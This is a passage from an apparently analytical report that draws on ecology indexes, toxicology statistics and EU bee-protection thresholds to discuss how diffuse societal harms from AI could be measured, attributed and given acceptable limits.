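V is vigour, the system's activity, such as the amount of plant matter it produces. O is organisation, a score from 0 to 1 for the diversity of its parts and the connections between them. R is resilience, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system keeps its structure and behaviour under stress.

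Suppose a lake has a vigour of 100, an organisation of 0.8 and a resilience of 0.5. Its index, H, is the product of the three, which is 40. Fertilizer then washes in and algae spread. Vigour rises to 180 because the lake produces much more plant matter, but organisation drops to 0.5 and resilience to 0.3, so H falls by about a third, to 27. H falls to zero if any component does.

The components are hard to measure. Costanza defines resilience as the largest stress a system can withstand without flipping to a new state, divided by the time it takes to recover. That ratio has units and no upper limit, so someone has to decide how to convert it to a score between 0 and 1. In *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, Costanza and Mageau (1999) tested a related method on six estuaries, using data on how material moves through their food webs. The relatively pristine Kromme estuary came out healthier than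 the polluted Swartkops. This is encouraging, but they had not set the boundaries of the "healthy" region beforehand, and they expected those boundaries to differ between types of ecosystem.

### Suter's critique

In *A Critique of Ecosystem Health Concepts and Indexes* (1993), Suter, who had introduced the term "assessment endpoint", attacked both the idea of ecosystem health and the indexes built on it. "Ecosystems are not organisms," he wrote, so they don't have the properties of organisms, such as health. An assessor can observe a salmon population or the area of a wetland but, on this view, not the health of a river.

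His other objections would apply even if everyone dropped the word "health". One is that good scores can cancel out bad ones. Suppose an assessor scores two streams out of ten for their fish, insects and plants. The first gets 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6, 6 and 7. Both average 6.3, although the first has lost nearly all its plants and the second is mediocre throughout. Karr's index has the same weakness. A stream with a perfect 60 drops to 52 whether two metrics fall from 5 to 1 or four fall from 5 to 3.

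The units of such an index also have no concrete meaning. A manager can weigh the loss of a thousand salmon against the benefits of a dam, but it is unclear what an eight-point drop in an index of biotic integrity represents or how much it matters.

Risk assessors also need to predict harm before it happens, but no laboratory test measures a change in biotic integrity. A manager can't diagnose the cause of a decline from the total either, since a fall from 60 to 52 could be due to silt, sewage or overfishing, each of which needs a different remedy.

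### Which objections the defenders answered

The defenders answered the objection about organisms best. Rapport (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, replied that nobody means the metaphor literally. He accepted that ecosystems are only "feebly controlled", but argued that stress can still break down the links within them and reduce what they provide for people. Costanza agreed that ecosystems lack the self-regulation of organisms, but said the two share other properties of complex living systems. Karr treated "health" as shorthand for good condition, as in "a healthy economy".

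Some critics had also objected that health is a value judgement. Rapport answered that this is also true in medicine, where people agree on the values so widely that they seldom notice them. The objection should not trouble anyone who uses assessment endpoints, because Suter's own first criterion for an endpoint is that society values it.

The word's defenders still disagreed about what should go into the index. Karr thought Costanza's formula was neither logical nor scientifically defensible. He argued that it would rate a naturally clear lake with little plant growth as less healthy than a murky, productive one. It would also rate sludge worms at a sewage outfall as healthy, because further disturbance hardly affects them. Costanza could answer that the worms would score badly for organisation. The clear lake is a stronger counterexample because it would lose points for low vigour even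 though nothing is wrong with it.

The replies are less convincing on diagnosis. Karr says that indexes like his are better than chemical standards at identifying the causes of damage. But a biologist makes the diagnosis from the separate metrics, such as the loss of the species most sensitive to silt. Rapport's example is Lake Washington in Seattle, where a scientist blamed urban sewage for the growth of algae and the water improved dramatically after the city diverted the sewage. People can therefore diagnose an ecosystem's problems, but the example doesn't show that an index helps them do so. Rapport also suggests that screening, early warning and risk assessment might each need separate indicators, which is close to Suter's position.

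Karr and Chu have a partial answer on prediction. A planner could use a graph of the index against paved land to estimate how far a stream's score would fall if a suburb were built beside it, but the graph wouldn't help them predict the effect of a new pesticide.

Good scores can still cancel bad ones. A very low score lowers the index more under Costanza's multiplication than under addition, but doubling the vigour still makes up for halving the resilience. As for units, Karr's score describes how far a stream is from an undisturbed one, but very different kinds of damage can produce the same score. Three decades after Karr's first index, *A general theory of multimetric indices and their properties* (2012) acknowledged that it was still uncertain why the approach can be effective, although biologists used it widely.

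The argument also continued inside EPA. In *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor*, a post on the agency's blog, Soderlund (2013) writes that Suter had recently watched members of a review panel disagree about his 20-year-old paper. She concludes that ecosystem health is a poor scientific tool but a useful phrase for talking to the public.

### The dispute over the Living Planet Index

An index can have problems even when all its components have the same units. The Zoological Society of London's Living Planet Index combines records of thousands of populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Its best-known result is that vertebrate populations have declined by almost 70% in 50 years.

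The index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the relative changes together and takes a root, so this does not mean that almost 70% of the animals have gone, though many people read it that way. Suppose two populations each start with 1,000 animals. One falls to 10, or 0.01 times its original size, and the other grows to 1,900, or 1.9 times. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.01 × 1.9, which is about 0.14, so the index falls by 86%, even though the total number of animals has fallen by less than 5%.

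*The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* gives a good argument for this method, describing the geometric mean as a sensitive measure that can give early warning of extinctions because populations shrink before species disappear. In the example, the total number of animals would barely show that the first population had almost vanished.

The weights also make a large difference. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) used records of 3,706 species to calculate the decline between 1970 and 2012. The decline was 20% without weights and 58% when each group and region was weighted by its number of species. The unweighted figure mostly reflects the animals that scientists happened to monitor. Weighting corrects for this, but a small number of records may then have to represent a very large group of species.

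In 2024, Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch argued in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* that the calculation itself exaggerates the decline. Other studies of the same records had found that increases and decreases roughly balance. Toszogyova and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to several mathematical problems that make the index more sensitive to decreases than to increases. A plain-language summary, *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, calls the 70% figure unsubstantiated but accepts that few people doubt the severity of biodiversity loss.

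Part of the dispute is over what to do when a survey finds no animals. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, whatever the other populations are, so the analyst has to adjust it, for example by replacing it with a small number. Suppose one population falls from 100 to 0 and another stays the same. The index falls by 90% if the analyst replaces the 0 with 1, and by 97% if the analyst uses 0.1.

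McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who maintain the index, responded in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. They explained why they treat zeros as they do and why they include short or patchy records. They mainly argue that these choices affect which animals and places the index represents. Leaving out patchy records may make the arithmetic more reliable, but it also removes populations from regions and animal groups with little monitoring. This trade-off justifies keeping the records, but it doesn't show that the 70% figure is right.

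### An overall score for AI

Some AI assessment scores already have the weakness that Suter described. In HumanAgencyBench, Anthropic's models ranked first overall but last for avoiding value manipulation. A health service that chose an assistant by its overall score could get one of the worst at avoiding value manipulation, the behaviour that matters most when patients discuss whether to continue treatment.

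A plain average of the six behaviours also gives asking clarifying questions the same weight as leaving people's values alone. Some of the behaviours may overlap too. An assistant that habitually asks questions could gain points both for clarifying and for encouraging learning. Rapport warns ecologists about this kind of double counting, because nutrient levels and plant growth, for example, can be two signs of the same condition.

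Composites that cover a whole society need even more care. The Metaculus index of how fast society takes up AI measures only exposure, so it could rise whether people's judgement was improving or getting worse. To measure harm, an assessor would have to combine endpoints such as accurate beliefs, unaided skill and influence over councils, and decide how much gain in one makes up for a loss in another.

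The choice of weights can determine whether the index rises or falls. For example, when a user switches to a better assistant and stops checking it, the share of answers they get right might rise from 90% to 98%, while the share of the assistant's mistakes they catch falls from 50% to zero. With equal weights, the index drops from 70 to 49, but it rises if accuracy gets more than about 86% of the weight. A developer and a critic could therefore report opposite trends from the same data and formula by choosing different weights.

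Karr's practice of testing metrics before adding them up would help. An assessor could compare hospitals or schools that use AI heavily with similar ones that use it little, and keep only the measurements that differ consistently between them. This would at least remove measurements that have nothing to do with AI, but the assessor would still need to choose weights, which depend on what people care about.

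### Averages, worst scores and profiles

Assessors who still want one number can combine the scores with a rule that makes it harder for good scores to cancel bad ones. The two streams from Suter's objection show how much the choice of rule matters.

| Rule | Stream scoring 9, 9, 1 | Stream scoring 6, 6, 7 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 | A gain of one point anywhere makes up for a loss of one point elsewhere |
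| Geometric mean | 4.3 | 6.3 | Doubling one score makes up for halving another |
| Worst component | 1 | 6 | Nothing makes up for the worst score |
| Profile | 9, 9, 1 | 6, 6, 7 | The reader decides what makes up for what |

The geometric mean is useful because the ranking of the streams stays the same if an assessor multiplies every fish score by ten, whereas with an average the fish scores would start to dominate the index. Its weakness is that a single zero makes the whole index zero, so the user who has stopped checking the assistant would score zero however accurate their beliefs had become.

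An index can combine averaging with multiplication. The V-Dem Institute's index of electoral democracy gives equal weight to a weighted average of five components and to their product, so clean elections can only partly make up for a loss of free expression.

The EU's Water Framework Directive goes further by basing a river's ecological status on its worst element, a rule known as "one out, all out". A river with excellent fish and terrible plants can't be classed as good, which addresses Suter's objection. But the rule also gives a river that scores 1 for fish, insects and plants the same class as one that scores 9, 9 and 1, so a council could restore the fish and insects without changing the river's class.

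Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose an assistant's true score is 6 on each of ten components, and each measurement has a typical error of one point. The lowest of the ten measured scores will average about 4.5, while the lowest of three would average about 5.2. Assessing more components would therefore make the same assistant look worse, which would give its developer a reason to argue for fewer.

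A profile, which reports every component separately, avoids these problems and keeps the information needed for diagnosis. It is usually the better choice for diffuse harms from AI, because people disagree about how to weigh the components against each other and each one may need a different remedy. But a company can advertise its best score and leave out the rest, and a busy minister may average the scores mentally, using weights that nobody else can see.

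An assessor can reduce both risks by fixing the list of components in advance and publishing all of them together. If one assistant is at least as good as another on every component and better on some, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Otherwise the assessor can report the weight at which the ranking changes, such as the 86% in the unchecked assistant example. The minister then has to decide only whether accuracy should get more weight than that, and can defend the decision in public.

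## Detecting a change and attributing it to AI

A profile might show a minister that doctors' unaided accuracy has fallen by three points in a year, but not whether chance could explain the fall or whether it would have happened without AI. To answer those questions, an assessor has to compare the doctors' results with others, such as their own results from earlier years or those of doctors who don't use AI.

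### Where a baseline comes from

Ecologists often take their baseline from a reference site, as Karr did when he scored streams against similar ones with little human influence. If they have records from before the stressor arrived, they can compare the same place before and after. They can also combine the two methods by measuring both an affected site and an unaffected one before and after the stressor arrives.

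Suppose a stream has 100 mayflies per square metre before farmers spray the fields beside it and 60 afterwards. Over the same period, a stream with no spraying nearby goes from 80 to 64. An assessor who looked only at the first stream would blame the spray for a loss of 40. One who compared the two streams only after the spraying would blame it for a loss of 4. The combined method subtracts the change in the second stream from the change in the first:

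(60 − 100) − (64 − 80) = −24

Ecologists call this a before-after control-impact design, and economists call the calculation difference-in-differences. The calculation is valid only if both streams would have lost the same number of mayflies without the spray. A longer run of earlier counts would help an assessor judge whether that is likely.

The choice of study design often changes the result. *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* (Christie, Abecasis and colleagues, 2020) applied different designs to the same 49 environmental datasets. Most pairs of designs disagreed on statistical significance in about 30% of cases. A larger sample doesn't remove the error that comes from the design, because it reduces only random noise. In simulations cited in *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems*, the two simpler designs got the direction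 of an effect right 70% of the time, and the combined design always did. Yet only 23% of the conservation studies and 36% of the social science studies that Christie and colleagues surveyed used the combined design or randomisation.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal, so the baseline can move without anyone noticing. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome and thought old anecdotes could help correct it. For example, a colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, off Denmark, where the tuna later all but disappeared.

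Researchers could see the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres only because the centres had records from before they introduced AI. A hospital that started keeping records afterwards would have taken the lower rate as normal. Questionnaires can also miss a change, because someone who answers that they rely on AI "about as much as most people" may be relying on it far more than anyone did two years earlier.

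Some baselines from before AI chatbots survive in exam results, hospital records and old surveys, but they are useful only if someone can repeat the measurement under the same conditions. Others can't be recovered because nobody recorded, for instance, how carefully pharmacists checked what they read online in 2019.

### What control remains once most people use AI?

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) describes a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including teaching, journalism and software development. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both the tools and training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, compared with about 40% where employers did none of these things.

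An assessor who treated the second group of workplaces as the control would underestimate any effect. Suppose using a chatbot lowers a person's score on a test of judgement by 10 points. Chatbot use differs by 53 percentage points between the two groups, so their average scores would differ by only 5.3 points. Effects on non-users would shrink the gap further. Humlum and Vestergaard found that even some workers who had never used a chatbot had taken on new tasks because of AI. A teacher who spends her evenings checking whether pupils wrote their own essays is affected by AI even if she doesn't use it.

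When a pollutant such as acid rain reaches every lake, ecologists have no unexposed lakes to study, so they often compare lakes along a gradient from light to heavy exposure. AI assessors could similarly compare light and heavy users. But people choose how much they use AI, and heavy users may have been less confident, busier or more curious to begin with.

### How a weak test can make a chemical look safe

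Even with a good control, a study may be too small to detect a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Scientists usually limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, but many set no limit on the risk of missing a real effect. The no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC), a standard result in toxicology, has this imbalance built in.

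The no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC) is the highest concentration in a test at which the animals' average response does not differ significantly from that of unexposed animals. Despite its name, the NOEC may not be safe, because a test with few or highly variable animals can miss a large effect. Poor experiments therefore tend to produce higher NOECs. *Alternatives for the no-observed-effect level* objects that this sends the "wrong signal" to those who supply the figures. A company that pays for a more precise experiment is likely to make its own chemical look worse.

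Crane and Newman (2000), in *What Level of Effect Is a No Observed Effect?*, estimated how much harm test animals suffered at the no observed effect concentration (NOEC). In long-term tests, the average ranged from 10% to 34%, depending on the type of test. They also used three statistical methods to reanalyse data from one experiment, in which fathead minnows were exposed to the wood preservative sodium pentachlorophenol. The NOEC corresponded to the death of 19% of the fish with the most powerful method, 34% with the second most powerful, and more than 51% with the weakest.

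The NOEC is easy to calculate and doesn't require the analyst to assume a particular relationship between dose and harm. According to *Relative robustness of NOEC and ECx against large uncertainties in data*, newer methods that account for the trend across concentrations avoid part of the problem. Most critics would rather fit a curve to all the results and estimate the concentration that causes, say, a 10% effect. This estimate has a margin of error, which a NOEC can't have.

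Moe, Fox and Wolf (2025) note in *Updating statistical practice in ecotoxicology* that the argument over banning the no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC) has lasted more than 30 years. They want fitted curves to be the default in international guidance that was due for revision in 2026. The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* still includes a worked NOEC calculation.

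Collecting more data doesn't always help. *Performance of honey bee colonies under a long‐lasting dietary exposure* describes an experiment with ten colonies per treatment each year. The researchers assessed each colony eight times and collected 714 records, but the experiment still did not meet the Authority's criteria for statistical power. Eight measurements of one colony contain less information than one measurement of each of eight colonies. Likewise, a million conversations with one version of one assistant are a single case in a study of how assistants in general affect people.

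### Reversing the burden of proof

In equivalence testing, the assessor first states the largest acceptable effect, then presumes that the true effect is larger until the data show otherwise. EPA's Test of Significant Toxicity applies this method to waste water. A laboratory can declare a sample non-toxic only by rejecting the hypothesis that the animals' response differs from the control by more than 25%.

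Two hypothetical trials measure an assistant's effect on people's unaided judgement, using a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. In both, people who used the assistant scored 2 points lower than those who didn't. The assessor decided beforehand that a fall of 5 points would be unacceptable.

| | 32 people in each group | 800 people in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in scores | −2 | −2 |
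| 95% confidence interval | About −12 to +8 | About −4 to just below 0 |
| Conventional test | No significant effect | Significant decline |
| Equivalence test | A fall of more than 5 points remains possible | Any fall is smaller than 5 points |

Under the conventional test, the assistant passes in the small trial, but the result of the large one counts against it. Under the equivalence test, it passes only in the large trial, so a developer who expects to pass has a reason to pay for the larger trial.

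Harmless things can fail a test that presumes harm. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* objects that EPA's method presumes waste water to be toxic and increases the risk of false violations. Fox, Diamond and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Statistical Approaches Applied to the Ceriodaphnia dubia Chronic Toxicity Method*, studied results from eight Californian laboratories that run toxicity tests on water fleas. The chance of declaring a sample toxic depended closely on how much the unexposed animals varied, and this variation differed between laboratories. Laboratories could reduce false failures under EPA's test by using more replicates.

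For AI, the objection has some merit when the burden falls on a small school or clinic, which could never recruit 1,600 people, but much less when it falls on a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Counting rare conversations

Statistical power is a particular problem when the harm is rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations, or about 1,140. The random error in such a count is roughly its square root, here 34. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 6% of the count, which puts the rate between 0.072% and 0.080%. If the researchers repeated the study a year later with the same sample size, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 12%.

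An assessor might be more interested in one group, such as teenagers or recently bereaved people. If that group accounted for 15,000 of the conversations, the same rate would yield only about 11 cases, and the 95% interval would run from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. Even if the true rate doubled by the following year, a comparison of the two years would miss the change about half the time, and in those cases a company could truthfully report "no significant increase" for the group.

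These margins cover only sampling error. If the AI rater wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. One of the rater's tasks was to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it flagged some conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master". For rare harms, an assessor may gain more from having people check the flagged conversations than from collecting another million conversations.

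### Why did disempowerment potential rise in 2025?

Sharma and colleagues also wanted to know whether the problem was growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers went back to conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which it keeps for longer. They sampled these by month, from late 2024 to late 2025, and rated them all with the same prompts.

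The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also seemed to rise that summer, then fell at the end of the period.

One possible cause is a change of subject, since users increasingly talked about high-risk matters such as relationships. But the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, at about the time of the sharp rise, but the increase built up over several months rather than all at once.

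The users may also have changed. More of them showed signs of vulnerability, such as isolation or a mental health crisis. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives had become so much worse in a year. They think users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

The rise could even be a side effect of better models. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with disempowerment potential and 400 complaints about simple failures, such as code that doesn't run. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the total falls to 800, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.3%, although there are still 50 such conversations. This could also happen within a single subject, so the check on subjects doesn't rule it out.

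Sharma and colleagues are right not to attribute the rise to any single cause, because a before-after comparison without a control can't separate these explanations. Anthropic could separate some of them by giving the older and newer models the same prompts, which would show whether the models' behavior had changed. It could also randomly assign users to an older or a newer model for a few weeks to find out whether people behave differently with the newer one.

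### One labour market, several entities

Labour economists have much better data than this, but they still disagree about how AI has affected employment, partly because they study different groups of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment. It also cites a British study that found firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts.

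Both patterns can appear in a single dataset. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do or help with, and split them into five groups from least to most exposed. The table gives the change in employment between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

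| Entity | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | About +6% |
| Workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in all occupations | About −2% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in the other three fifths | About +10% |

An assessor who chose the first row as the entity would report steady growth and miss the decline among young people in exposed jobs. The last two rows show that their employment stood at 89% of its earlier level, compared with 110% for young people in less exposed jobs. The first figure is 19% below the second, a gap that had been 15% in July 2025. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they were dismissing more.

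Other 2026 studies are consistent with this account once it is clear which entity each one measured. *Generative AI*, published in October by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

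*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among American graduates in the summer of 2026. This result doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed.

### Did AI cause the fall in young people's jobs?

Much of the dispute over cause is about the baseline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the main objection in its title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging in some ways, particularly around the pandemic, but reply that by November 2022 the exposed jobs had roughly regained their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall took them below it. The fall is also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, which rising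 interest rates would not obviously explain.

The case is also weaker because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires, and because it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured an effect of AI.

The strongest challenge comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. If AI were replacing junior staff where employers used it, the adopters should have cut back more.

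This is good evidence against the simplest account, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI. An accounting firm without chatbots may stop recruiting graduates because it expects to need fewer of them soon. Another may lose clients to a rival that uses AI. In both cases AI reduces hiring at the control firms, so the difference between adopters and non-adopters disappears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise these problems and add that adopters may differ from other firms in ways that hide an effect.

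The Danish data also stop in December 2024, when AI could do far less of a junior employee's work than it can in late 2026. Young people have clearly fared worse in jobs exposed to AI in more than one country, but the evidence that AI is the reason is suggestive at best.

### Designs that could attribute a change to AI

Economists have to make do with whatever adoption happens to occur. An assessor who starts early enough can arrange a better comparison.

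| Design | Who is compared | Main weakness for slow, widespread harms |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | People who get the AI by chance and people who don't | The control group can use another AI, and most trials are short |
| Randomised encouragement | People offered free tools or training by chance and people who aren't | It works only if the offer changes how much people use AI |
| Staggered rollout | Organisations that already have the AI and those still waiting | The comparison ends when the last organisation starts |
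| Long-running panel | The same people before and after they adopt AI, alongside non-adopters | People choose whether to adopt |

Randomising access to AI is the clearest way to establish cause, but assessors can rarely keep people away from AI for years. Randomly offering some people encouragement to use it is more practical because nobody has to give anything up. If the offer raised use from 40% to 93%, an increase of 0.53, and lowered average test scores by 5.3 points, dividing 5.3 by 0.53 would give an average drop of 10 points among people who used AI because of the offer. This calculation fails if the offer also affects people who don't take it up, for example because they now have to check their colleagues' AI-written work.

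To include such effects, an assessor can randomise whole hospitals. The price is a loss of power, because doctors in one hospital resemble each other. With m doctors in each hospital and a correlation of ρ between them, a sample of n doctors is worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 40 hospitals with 50 doctors each and a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 doctors are worth about 580.

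A health service that can't install a system everywhere at once could draw lots for the order in which hospitals receive it. The last hospitals then serve as the control for the first. But an 18-month rollout can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. The analyst also has to avoid using the first hospitals as a control for the last, because if skills are still declining in the first hospitals, the later ones will look better than they should.

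The Danish study is a recent example of a panel. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours going back to 2008. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore compare adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Reporting that limit is much more informative than reporting only "no significant effect".

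The study did find changes in the work itself. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. An assessor who measured only pay would have missed these changes.

Tax records don't show whether people can still do their work unaided or whether their beliefs are accurate. Statistical agencies could add a short test of either to a panel like this and repeat it every year. They would have no scores from before AI, so the first round should include as many people as possible who have not yet used AI at work.

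## Deciding how much change is unacceptable

A yearly panel might show that people who use AI at work score two points lower on an unaided test than they would have without it. A statistician can work out how certain that figure is, but not whether two points is too many. European pesticide regulators have faced the same problem for years, because the law lets them approve only products with no "unacceptable effects" on the environment but gives no figure for what is unacceptable.

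### From a legal goal to a specific protection goal

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides and genetically modified crops for the EU, fills this gap with specific protection goals, which are assessment endpoints with limits attached. Its *Guidance to develop specific protection goals options for environmental risk assessment* (2016) describes three steps for writing one.

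Assessors first list the ecosystem services that a product could affect, such as pollination. They then identify the living things that provide each service, such as honey bees for pollination. A rare butterfly with no practical use can also be included, because EFSA counts people's wish to conserve a species as a cultural service. Finally, assessors describe the protection in five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Some of EFSA's options |
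|---|---|---|
| Entity | What do we want to protect? | Individual, population, functional group, community, habitat |
| Attribute | Which property of it matters? | Survival, growth, reproduction, abundance, behaviour |
| Magnitude | How large an effect can we tolerate? | Negligible, small, medium, large |
| Period | For how long? | Days, months, years, generations |
| Area | Where? | In the field, at its edge, in the watershed, across a region |

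EPA's generic endpoints cover only the top two rows. The other rows matter because an effect that is tolerable in one place or for a short time may be intolerable elsewhere or if it lasts longer. EFSA's approach can allow even a large effect in ditches and ponds at the edge of a field, if it lasts no more than eight weeks and causes no intolerable harm downstream. In waters covered by the EU's Water Framework Directive, no demonstrable harm to biodiversity is tolerable.

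The choice of entity also determines which losses are acceptable. If assessors protect a population, the deaths of some individuals are acceptable. If they protect only a process, such as the decay of dead leaves, even the loss of a species is acceptable as long as other species perform its role.

EFSA warns against leaving words such as "small" undefined, and it states one of its goals for wild plants in exact numbers. In 90% of cases, 95% of plant species at the edge of a sprayed field should receive no more than the dose that causes a 10% effect.

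EFSA's scientists propose options of this kind and describe the environmental consequences of each. Officials at the European Commission and in the member states then weigh those consequences against costs and benefits and choose an option. Officials make this choice because it involves values that natural science cannot settle. For invasive plant pests, EFSA only estimates the likely damage and leaves officials to decide how much is tolerable.

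This division of labour works only if officials give assessors clear policy goals and a definition of harm. Devos, Craig and colleagues (2019) report in *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments* that the lack of these still often holds assessors back.

### From 7% to 10% for honey bees

In 2013 EFSA published guidance on testing pesticides for their effects on honey bees, bumblebees and solitary bees. Experts from the member states had agreed that a pesticide should reduce the number of bees in a honey bee colony by no more than 7%. According to *European Countries “improve” bees’ protection against pesticides by allowing important mortalities*, a statement by the anti-pesticide campaign group PAN Europe, EFSA had concluded that a colony could survive a reduction of that size after one exposure to one pesticide.

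National governments had to endorse the guidance, and they never did. PAN Europe says that agriculture ministers feared it would take too many pesticides off the market. In July 2019 national experts approved one part of it, which Agence Europe's *Pesticides and bees experts from twenty eight approved modification of uniform principles* describes as very small. That part covered acute exposure but not chronic toxicity or harm to larvae, and the European Parliament objected. EUbusiness reported that members called it "unacceptable" that governments opposed full implementation.

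The Commission had already asked EFSA to revise the guidance. The timeline in EFSA's *Pesticides and bees* shows the work passing back and forth between scientists and officials. In June 2020 EFSA offered officials four ways of setting the limit. It then reviewed the evidence on how many bees die even without pesticides, and in March 2021 published a method based on how much colonies naturally vary in size. On 28 June 2021 ministers backed a limit of 10%.

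Natural variation is presumably appealing as a limit because colonies already cope with it. But in a normal year, a colony that is 10% smaller than average has neighbours that are larger than average, whereas a pesticide could shrink all the colonies at once, including those that were already weak.

In *Commission welcomes political support by Member States* (2021), the European Commission gave two reasons for the 10% limit: it was significantly stricter than existing guidance, and it was "realistic" because field studies could measure whether a product met it. PAN Europe, which had asked for 5%, said the new limit would keep harmful products on the market. The two sides were using different baselines. The limit was stricter than the 2002 scheme that regulators were still using, but weaker than the 7% that governments had never adopted.

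The argument about field studies has some merit, because the number of colonies a study needs rises quickly as the limit falls. Suppose colony sizes have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a reduction as large as the limit. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, they would need about 50 colonies in each group for a limit of 10%, 100 for 7% and 200 for 5%. Real studies need more, because colonies beside the same field are not independent.

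A limit that nobody can check gives bees little protection, but in this example a company could test the 7% limit by using twice as many colonies. The cost of a study doesn't affect how much harm a colony can bear. If officials decide that the extra protection isn't worth the expense, they should say that they chose 10% for that reason, so that nobody mistakes it for a biological safety threshold.

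PAN Europe also objected that the limit assumes a single exposure, while real bees encounter many pesticides. If three products each shrank a colony by 10%, and the effects multiplied before it could recover, the colony would end up 27% smaller without any product breaking the limit. With a limit of 5%, the loss could still reach 14%, so a stricter limit for each product only partly solves the problem. EFSA's *Risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023) acknowledges that the revised guidance doesn't cover combined exposure to different pesticides over a season.

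### No number for wild bees, and no guidance in force

EFSA published the revised guidance in May 2023. It had too little evidence to support a figure for bumblebees and solitary bees, and a majority of member states chose what EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* calls an "undefined threshold" until better data are available. Companies will have to carry out field studies more often, which should help supply those data. PAN Europe welcomed the inclusion of wild bees as a major step forward in *A new guidance document to better protect bees against pesticides*, but still regretted the 10% threshold.

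If the threshold is undefined, a regulator with the results of a field study still has no agreed way to decide whether the product passes. Leaving it undefined is at least more honest than copying the 10% threshold for honey bees, which could be far too lax for solitary bees.

The revised guidance was still not in force in May 2026. Williams (2026) explains in *Regulation 1107/2009*, a Commission presentation from that month, that the EU must first amend its rules on what data companies submit and how regulators evaluate the data. Member states might vote on the amendments in June. Even if they vote then, the Council and Parliament would have three months to examine the amendments and a two-year transition would follow, so full application would not begin until about autumn 2028.

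A week after the presentation, PAN Europe (2026) complained to the Commission that the vote kept being postponed and that regulators still relied on the 2002 scheme, which covers only honey bees. In October the group wrote in *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) that EU meetings on pesticides had been at a standstill for over a year.

The delay has affected at least one pesticide assessment. According to PAN Europe's letter, the Commission has acknowledged that regulators could not adequately evaluate the effects of the insecticide flupyradifurone on wild bees, either at first approval or at renewal, because they had no suitable guidance. In July 2025 the EU extended the insecticide's approval to June 2029.

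Unadopted methods can still influence decisions. Simon Delso notes in *Bee Guidance Document Saga*, a beekeepers' account of the dispute, that EFSA used its 2013 methods to assess neonicotinoids and later the insecticide sulfoxaflor. EFSA found unacceptable risks, and the EU restricted use of these insecticides to greenhouses. AI assessors could likewise publish a proposed limit and report results against it before any government agrees to it.

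### Setting the limit at an earlier step

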